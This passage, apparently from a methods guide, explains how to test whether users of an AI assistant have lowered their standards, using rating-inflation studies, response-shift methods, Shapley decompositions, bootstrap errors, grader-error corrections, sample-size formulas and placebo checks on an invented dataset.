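Marking a mistake probably makes it look more serious than if the user had found it alone, so *t* may be too low in both months. The change in *t* is still informative if the marking looks the same each time. A bigger problem is that people who find several planted errors start looking for more, so they no longer check answers as they do at work. Planting perhaps two errors in 20 answers limits this. The errors should also vary in seriousness, because users may have become more tolerant of clumsy sentences while staying strict about sums. Researchers should tell participants about every planted error afterwards.

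### Ratings that rose faster than satisfaction

Few companies will have stored reference answers in month 1. An analyst with only old records can look for a second measure of the same experience that is less likely to have drifted, and check whether the two have diverged. The closest worked example is *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022), which studied five online marketplaces where buyers' ratings of sellers had risen over time. It used detailed records from one of them, where employers hire workers for remote jobs such as programming and data entry.

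After each job, the employer could leave a written review and a public score of one to five stars. In a 2020 draft of the article, Filippas and colleagues report that the share of workers getting five stars grew from 33% to 85% in six years. Workers might have improved, or the site might have become better at matching them to jobs. The researchers compared the stars with two other measures to find out how much of the rise reflected greater satisfaction.

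#### Private scores

In 2013 the site began asking employers a private question, at first whether they would hire the person again, and promised not to show the answers to workers or other employers. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% gave four or more stars publicly, while almost nobody who was satisfied in private gave a bad public score. From June 2014 employers answered the private question on a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly, and the two moved 3.5 percentage points apart.

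The same employers were scoring the same jobs, so a change in workers or tasks could not easily have produced both trends. Filippas and colleagues also tested whether employers had become stricter in private while their satisfaction grew, and rejected that explanation.

#### Early words and later stars

The private scores covered less than a year, so the researchers used the written reviews to study the longer trend. They trained a model on 1,492 reviews from the earliest quarter of their data to predict star ratings from words and short phrases, then applied it to every later review. Its predictions estimate how many stars the early employers would have given someone they described in those words.

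The average score rose from 3.96 stars at the start of 2006 to 4.86 at the start of 2016, but the predicted score reached only 4.25. The part of the rise that the wording doesn't account for is

(4.86 − 4.25) ÷ (4.86 − 3.96) = 68%

or 67.7% before rounding. The published article attributes much of the rise to lower standards, and the working papers put different numbers on it. The earlier *Reputation in the Long-Run*, by Filippas and Horton, gives at least 35–45%. A 2019 draft by Filippas, Horton and Golden has the 67.7% figure, and also 56.6% from a model trained on a larger set of reviews from a later period. Since the answer depends this much on the version and the training data, "much of the rise" is a better summary than any one percentage.

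In a simpler comparison that needs no model, the 2019 draft matched 7,300 pairs of identical sentences from reviews written in 2008 and 2015. The matched 2015 reviews scored 0.11 stars higher on average, about half of the 0.21-star rise in all scores between those years. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

### Whether the same thing happens to a machine

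Filippas and colleagues think the scores rose because bad ratings are costly to give. The worker may complain or refuse further jobs, and many employers simply don't want to harm someone's prospects. In their model, an employer who got bad work gives a good rating anyway when

*b* ≤ *c* × Δ*w*

where *b* is the satisfaction of telling the truth, Δ*w* is the pay the worker would lose from a bad rating, and *c* is the share of that loss the employer feels. Suppose half the workers succeed at 80% of jobs and the other half at 20%. If every employer is honest, a bad rating lowers a worker's expected pay by 36% of the value of a successful job. If hardly any are, the loss is 18%, because a good rating no longer proves much.

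In the formal model, the penalty therefore shrinks as false praise spreads. This is hard to reconcile with Filippas and colleagues' verbal explanation that four stars becomes a damaging score once everyone else has five. The model can't represent that effect because it has only good and bad ratings.

Their best evidence that the consequences of a bad rating deter people from giving one comes from March 2015, when the site began publishing averages of the private scores. It updated each worker's average only after five new scores, so workers generally couldn't tell who had marked them down. Private scores started rising at once, while the tone of written reviews changed little. Reluctance to hurt workers explains this more easily than fear of retaliation does.

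A thumbs down can't harm an assistant's career, and nobody else sees it. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation in product ratings for much the same reason, but product ratings can still inflate. In *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, Janssen and Ribar (2025) analysed about 5.45 million English reviews from Vivino, a wine app. The average score rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while scores predicted from the text hardly changed. Reviewers with many followers inflated their scores slightly more than the rest.

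The wine result is less certain than it looks because Janssen and Ribar's sample held at most the 100 most recent reviews of each wine, so its older reviews come disproportionately from wines that few people review. They cite earlier work showing that popular wines get higher scores on Vivino. If popularity raises star ratings without changing what people write, some of the apparent inflation comes from a change in which wines the sample contains. Still, ratings may inflate even when the thing being rated has no feelings.

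#### A lower bar for stars or for work

In the labour market, the quality of work that earned a public five-star rating fell. But an employer who gives five stars to someone they would definitely not rehire hasn't accepted the work. In the threshold model, *r* may not have moved at all, and only the link between the verdict and the rating may have changed. *Reputation Inflation* is therefore good evidence that rating habits can drift a long way, and it provides a useful method for detecting that drift, but it doesn't show people becoming content with worse work.

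### Comparing thumbs with users' replies

For an assistant, the method uses conversations in which the user rated an answer and wrote a reply. A model trained on month 1 predicts from the wording of the reply how likely a thumbs up is. Suppose the thumbs-up share in these conversations rises from 60% to 72% by month 7, while the share predicted from the wording rises to 64%. Friendlier wording accounts for 4 of the 12 points. The other 8 appear to come from users giving a thumbs up with words that used to come with a thumbs down.

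That reading depends on how well the model detects real changes. Many replies carry little information, and from a reply like "thanks" the model will predict something close to the month 1 average. If users become happier for good reasons, the prediction will reflect only part of the improvement, and the rest will look like inflation. To check, the company could give a random group of users a weaker assistant for a few days in month 1. If their thumbs-up share drops by 10 points and the prediction drops by only 5, the model captures about half of any real change. The predicted 4-point rise would then represent about 8 points of real improvement, leaving 4 points unexplained instead of 8.

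The labour-market estimates could have the same problem. Filippas and colleagues call theirs a lower bound because reviewers may also have started writing "great" where they once wrote "good", but it is a lower bound only if the model doesn't understate real improvements. They looked for such biases and found none. Matching identical sentences doesn't fully solve the problem either, since the people who wrote "good job" in 2015 may have been happier than those who wrote it in 2008. It is harder to explain in this way why work described as "terrible" received a whole extra star.

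#### If the wording drifts too

If users' praise becomes more effusive as their ratings rise, the predicted share rises too, and the method misses some of the inflation. With assistants, praise seems at least as likely to become less effusive. People write reviews for others to read, but their replies to a chatbot are mostly instructions, and they may stop saying "perfect, thank you" once the novelty fades. The predicted share would then fall, and the analyst would wrongly report that thumbs-up ratings had become inflated.

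Specific complaints are more reliable evidence than tone. "The total is wrong" probably means the same in both months, though users who check less will write it less often. The analyst can also train a second model on month 7 and apply it to month 1. If the two models give different estimates of how much of the rise the wording explains, the wording has probably changed meaning.

Even if users' wording is stable, it can't show whether their threshold has fallen. Suppose a user who once rejected summaries that missed a point now accepts them. She gives a thumbs up and writes "great", and means both. Her score and wording rise together, so the method attributes the whole gain to better answers. In the invented dataset, where thresholds did fall, comparing thumbs with replies would probably show no problem. A measure that doesn't depend on the user's satisfaction would work better, such as how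 often a colleague later had to correct the work.

### Borrowing from health surveys

Researchers who ask people about their health have long faced the same difficulty, which they call response shift. A patient who has lived with a chronic illness for a year may rate her health 7 out of 10 where she once rated it 5, with no physical improvement. Her scale may have moved, so that she now counts the same pain as mild, or she may have changed what she values or what she takes "good health" to mean.

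A user of an AI assistant may lower his threshold for accuracy, start to care more about speed than polish, or come to think of an answer as a draft to edit instead of a finished product. Each change raises his acceptance rate, but only the first is a lowered standard in the strict sense. Asking users to give the reason for each verdict on a reference answer helps to tell these changes apart.

One common method, the then-test, asks patients after treatment to score again how they were before it. The difference between the original score and the new one estimates the shift in their standards. However, people who believe a treatment worked may remember their earlier state as worse than it was. Studies of assistants can avoid this memory problem by storing an answer and showing it to the same person again.

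Anchoring vignettes correct for differences in how people use a scale. Respondents each score their own situation and the same short description of an invented person. In a survey about an assistant, the vignette could describe a user who got a usable report with two factual errors. If a continuing user's score for her own experience rises from 7 to 8, and her score for the vignette rises from 5 to 6, her experience hasn't improved relative to the vignette.

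The correction assumes that people judge the vignette by the same standard as their own case and understand it the same way each time. Someone who has just learned how much trouble a factual error can cause may score the vignette lower without having changed how she uses the scale. Vignettes are easy to add to a yearly survey, but people responding to them give opinions about an imagined answer, whereas with reference answers they make a decision about a real one.

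### People who returned after two years

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people over a longer period and comes close to a reference-answer test. In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries described how they wanted an AI to behave and rated answers from 21 models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Two years later, 530 of them returned to compare four models without knowing which was which.

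Kirk and colleagues had trained two of the models on the 2023 ratings, one on everyone's ratings together and one adapted to each individual. Participants preferred these two to a generic model and to one that relied on a written description of the user. The 2023 ratings therefore still helped predict what people liked two years later. But the individually adapted model did only slightly better than the one trained on everyone's ratings, so the result is stronger evidence about widely shared tastes than about whether each person's own taste had stayed the same.

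Preferences of this kind also don't reveal a threshold. A user whose standard fell from 60 to 55 would still rank four models in the same order. The study links people's stated preferences across the two years, but someone who still wants the accurate, concise answers they described in 2023 may now put up with less accuracy. The "Terrible" to "Perfect" scores don't show whether standards fell either, because people scored different models' answers in each round.

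The original answers and each person's scores for them still exist, so researchers could ask the people who came back to score some of the answers again. After two years, few would remember their original scores. Only about a third of the original participants returned, however, so researchers would need to check, as with any repeat test, whether those who returned differ from those who did not.

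### The effect of what users expect

Users' expectations can also change how they judge an answer. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. An introductory page described the model accurately, or as a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who had read a deflated one rated it at 4.79. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still present.

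That lasting gap is more impressive because people with inflated expectations were using worse models on average and still rated them higher. Their models were worse because the design could oversell only a weak or middling model and undersell only a middling or strong one. Changes in people's impressions depended on whether the model had met their expectations, and had no clear link to the quality of the work they produced with it. Some of that contrast may arise because participants reported both their expectations and their impressions, whereas another model graded the work.

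Morabito and colleagues measured people's impressions of a model over a single session, and didn't ask whether they would accept a particular answer. The study came closer to measuring acceptance in a task that involved inventing humorous acronyms, where people with inflated expectations submitted wording about twice as close to the model's own. These people may have trusted the model more, but they also tended to have weaker models, which could also explain the difference.

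Publicity between month 1 and month 7 can distort a test of standards by changing what people expect of AI and so how they judge the same stored answer. Reference answers should therefore carry no model name or date. To measure how much reputation matters, an analyst can label an answer as the newest model's for a random half of the judges and as an old model's for the other half. If the label changes acceptance by 1 point in month 1 and 4 points in month 7, users have come to rely more on the model's name when they judge its answers.

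## Combining the adjustments and reporting what remains

The adjustments can now account for all 19.3 points of the rise in acceptance rate in the invented dataset. The table starts from month 7's rate and undoes one change at a time until it reaches month 1's.

| Change undone | Acceptance rate afterwards | Points explained | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (month 7 as recorded) | 86.8% | – | – |
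| Tasks go back to half easy, half hard | 77.2% | 9.6 | Task labels |
| Entrants come out | 76.0% | 1.2 | User identifiers |
| Stayers get the old model back | 72.0% | 4.0 | A holdout |
| Stayers return to their old standards | 70.0% | 2.0 | Reference answers |
| Leavers come back | 67.5% | 2.5 | Month 1 records |

The 2.0 points can be attributed to lowered standards only because no user's prompting or checking changed in this dataset. With real records and no reference answers, an accurate label for that row would be "change within stayers, same tasks and model".

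### When the order changes the answer

If the analyst limits both months to stayers before adjusting for tasks, removing the entrants explains 0.8 points instead of 1.2, and the change in tasks explains 10.0 instead of 9.6. This happens because the easier task mix adds 12 points to a strict user's acceptance rate but only 9 to a lenient user's. The entrants are all lenient, so the easier mix raises the average rate more once they are removed.

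The order of the adjustments can also change how many points are attributed to lowered standards. If the analyst restores the old standards before removing the entrants from the average, lowered standards explain 1.2 points and the entrants explain 2.0. The total is 19.3 points in either order.

Sometimes a different choice reverses a conclusion. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) studied intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates. Mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher among men than women, and they asked how much of that gap came from differences in the patients' condition on admission. Those differences added 2.1 points to men's mortality when estimated using the link between condition and death found among women, but subtracted 0.7 points when estimated using the link found among men, though the second figure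 was not clearly different from zero. Across 139 subsets of the patients, ordinary linear regression gave at least one such reversal in 27, but only two were significant at the 5% level. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both versions.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley decomposition avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them. It comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, explain that it is the only method with all four of these properties: the parts add up to the total, the order has no effect, a cause that never changes the outcome gets zero, and the parts scale with the outcome and add across outcomes. Kitagawa's two-part split is the Shapley decomposition for two causes.

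Five causes can be arranged in 120 orders, but the analyst needs only the 32 acceptance rates that result from switching each cause on or off. For each cause, she compares the rate with and without it for every combination of the others, and gives each comparison the weight

*k*! × (*n* − *k* − 1)! ÷ *n*!

where *n* is the number of causes and *k* is how many of the others are switched on. The last column below assumes that the leavers would have kept their old standards.

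| Cause | Tasks first | Entrants and leavers first | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 9.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Entrants | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Leavers | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| New model | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Lowered standards | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The 1.4-point figure averages the effect of lowered standards over four different populations, in which stayers make up from half to all of the users. No group of users changed by that amount. One of the four populations never existed, because it contains both the people who left and the people who replaced them. Quintero and colleagues raise the related objection that an average hides the disagreement when two orders of adjustment give opposite signs.

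For a study of standards, I would choose the order based on the question. The analyst is looking for a change in stayers, so they have to remove the entrants before measuring it. The Shapley figures are more useful to someone who wants to divide the headline rise among its causes and has no reason to put one first.

### Putting a margin of error on the result

A bootstrap estimates the margin of error by repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data. The analyst should resample whole users, with replacement, and keep all of each user's conversations from both months. She then recalculates everything, including any weights for people who left, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

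*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how much it matters to keep related observations together, using language model tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one reading test, the standard error was 1.34 points when the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage and 0.44 when it didn't.

Resampling users doesn't account for events that affect everyone at once, such as an outage or a week of bad publicity. Chen and colleagues got a standard error of 0.07 points for their monthly trend on Chatbot Arena when they allowed only for correlation between votes on the same pair of models. It rose to 0.18 when they also allowed for events that affected all votes in a week. An analyst with only two months of data can't tell how much ordinary months differ, however many users she has. Data from the months in between would help her estimate this.

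#### Errors in the labels

If a model grades acceptance, its mistakes affect the estimate too. Let *f* be the share of rejected answers that it marks as accepted, and *m* the share of accepted answers that it marks as rejected. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction, which in these terms is

corrected rate = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (1 − *m* − *f*)

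Suppose *f* is 20% and *m* is 5% in both months. If true acceptance rises from 70% to 72%, the measured rate rises from 72.5% to 74%, a quarter less than the true increase. Now suppose true acceptance stays at 70% but *f* grows to 25%, perhaps because users complain more tersely and the grader misses more of their complaints. The measured rate again rises from 72.5% to 74%, so we can't distinguish the two cases using the measured rate alone.

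An automatic scorer with high overall accuracy can still distort a comparison. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, using prompts that put different amounts of pressure on the models. The scorer that marked unsupported claims had an overall F1 score (a common accuracy measure) of 0.916 out of 1. But its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the prompts, although the samples were small. One difference between prompts was 9.3 points when measured by the scorer and 2.3 when measured by a second model, which Crayton used as the reference in place of human judges.

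Correcting the labels also adds uncertainty, because the analyst has to estimate *f* and *m* from a hand-checked sample. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that tests models for authoritarian leanings, accounts for this by resampling the checked examples along with the main data. With 500 accepted and 500 rejected answers checked by hand in each month, uncertainty about the grader alone gives the corrected change a margin of about 3 points either way, which would obscure a 2-point effect. Crayton recommends having raters label matched cases from both sides of the comparison, which tests the difference directly.

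#### Choices that could have gone another way

The analyst has also made choices that another careful analyst might make differently, such as how finely to label tasks or how long a user must be inactive to count as having left. Three sets of task labels, two inactivity limits, two minimum numbers of conversations, and capped or uncapped weights give 24 versions of the analysis. Running all the reasonable versions is called a multiverse analysis. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reports such an analysis of an earlier study, in which only a few versions gave results similar to the original.

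Chen and colleagues report 28 versions of their main estimate. The monthly rise in "both are bad" votes ranges from 0.97 to 2.61 points, and all but one of the estimates are statistically significant.

Adding weak versions of an analysis can make a sound result look doubtful. *IPMAN* (2026) cites critics who accuse some multiverse analyses of "flooding the zone". In the invented dataset, a version that includes leavers in month 1 gives a rise of 8.5 points instead of 6.0. The analyst already knows what is wrong with that version, so it doesn't belong in the range. Changing the task mix is a fairer test. Using month 7's mix instead of month 1's changes the rise among everyone present, but the rise among stayers is 6.0 either way.

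### How many users the study needs

Miller gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models on the same questions. It works equally well for comparing two months with the same users:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*² ÷ *K*₁ + *σ*² ÷ *K*₇) ÷ *δ*²

Here *n* is the number of users, *δ* is the change to detect, and *K*₁ and *K*₇ are the conversations per user in each month. *σ*² is the chance variance of a single verdict, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 when acceptance is near 70%, and *ω*² is the variance in how much users really change. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is there (80% power).

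With ten conversations a month, a 2-point change and no real differences between users, this gives

7.84 × (0 + 0.021 + 0.021) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 820 users

But users do differ, and if their real changes typically vary by 10 points around the average, the study needs about 1,020 of them. If each user has only one conversation a month, it needs about 8,200 users even without such differences. The grader with constant errors described above shrinks the measured change from 2 points to 1.5, which raises the number of users needed from 820 to about 1,400.

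Comparing a holdout with everyone else takes more users because both groups' changes are uncertain. Detecting a 2-point difference between two equal groups takes about 1,650 users in each, or 3,300 in total. If the group with the new model is very large, its uncertainty hardly matters, and the holdout needs only slightly more than 820 users.

Even then, a study can detect a change without measuring it precisely. If a study of 820 users found that lowered standards had added exactly 2 points, the margin would be about 1.4 points either way, so the true effect might be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.4 points.

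### Two checks on the method

A placebo analysis tests the adjustments on an outcome where the true effect is known to be zero. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) describes it as the most widely used supplementary analysis of its kind. For an assistant, the analyst could use the share of coding requests where the first answer runs without an error. A user's standards can't affect that share, because the user hasn't reacted yet. Among holdout users kept on the old model, with the task mix fixed, it should stay the same. If it rises by 2 points, users are probably bringing easier work under the same labels or writing better requests, and a 2-point rise in acceptance is no longer evidence of lower standards.

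A result near zero is reassuring only if the check could have found a problem. *The Role of Placebo Samples in Observational Studies* (2022) warns that a check may fail to detect bias because it has too little data. A placebo change of 0.3 points with a margin of error of 2.5 would be consistent with a bias as large as the effect. Several placebos are better than one. *Evaluating the impact of instrumental variables in propensity score models* (2024), a comparison of two blood-thinning drugs, used 49 outcomes that the two drugs should affect equally, and estimated the remaining bias from the spread of the results.

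Dates can also serve as placebos. Chen and colleagues estimated how far verdicts jumped at 11 major changes to Arena's web page, then did the same at 36 dates with no major change nearby. The average jump was 1.6 points in both cases, so the page changes don't seem to have had much effect. But 14% of the placebo jumps were significant at the 5% level, when about 5% should have been. Tests for a jump on a model's release date are therefore likely to produce more false positives than the standard errors imply.

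For the other check, the analyst simulates data with a known answer, such as the invented dataset, and runs it through the same code as the real records. The code should return a 6.0-point rise among stayers and a 2.0-point rise in a holdout. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, the estimates should average close to those figures, and about 95% of the intervals should contain them. When the simulated standards don't change at all, the code should detect a change only about 5% of the time.

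This mostly catches coding mistakes, because the simulated users behave as the method assumes. A harder test keeps real users' tasks, activity and departures and replaces only their verdicts with simulated ones. The analyst can then make users leave after a bad month, or make the tasks under one label get easier, and measure how far the estimate is from the true value.

### Judging a published claim

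Someone reading a claim that users have lowered their standards usually can't rerun the analysis, but can look for the answers to five questions.

- Whose standards? If the study didn't follow the same people, it can't conclude that anyone changed. Hicke and Tomlinson traced much of the change on Bing Copilot to new users.
- On which tasks? Without comparable tasks, a study can't conclude that people now accept worse answers to the same work.
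- With which model? If the study doesn't give a fixed version, or compare users with a holdout, it can't conclude that the users changed and the product didn't.
- Who left? If the study doesn't report this, its conclusion can't extend to everyone who started. It may not hold even for the people who stayed, if others quit after a bad month.
- What was judged twice? If nobody judged the same stored answers at both dates, the study can't separate a lower threshold from better requests. Chen and colleagues had 1,292 voter identifiers that judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, but the voters saw new answers each time. Ruling out less careful reading takes planted errors as well.
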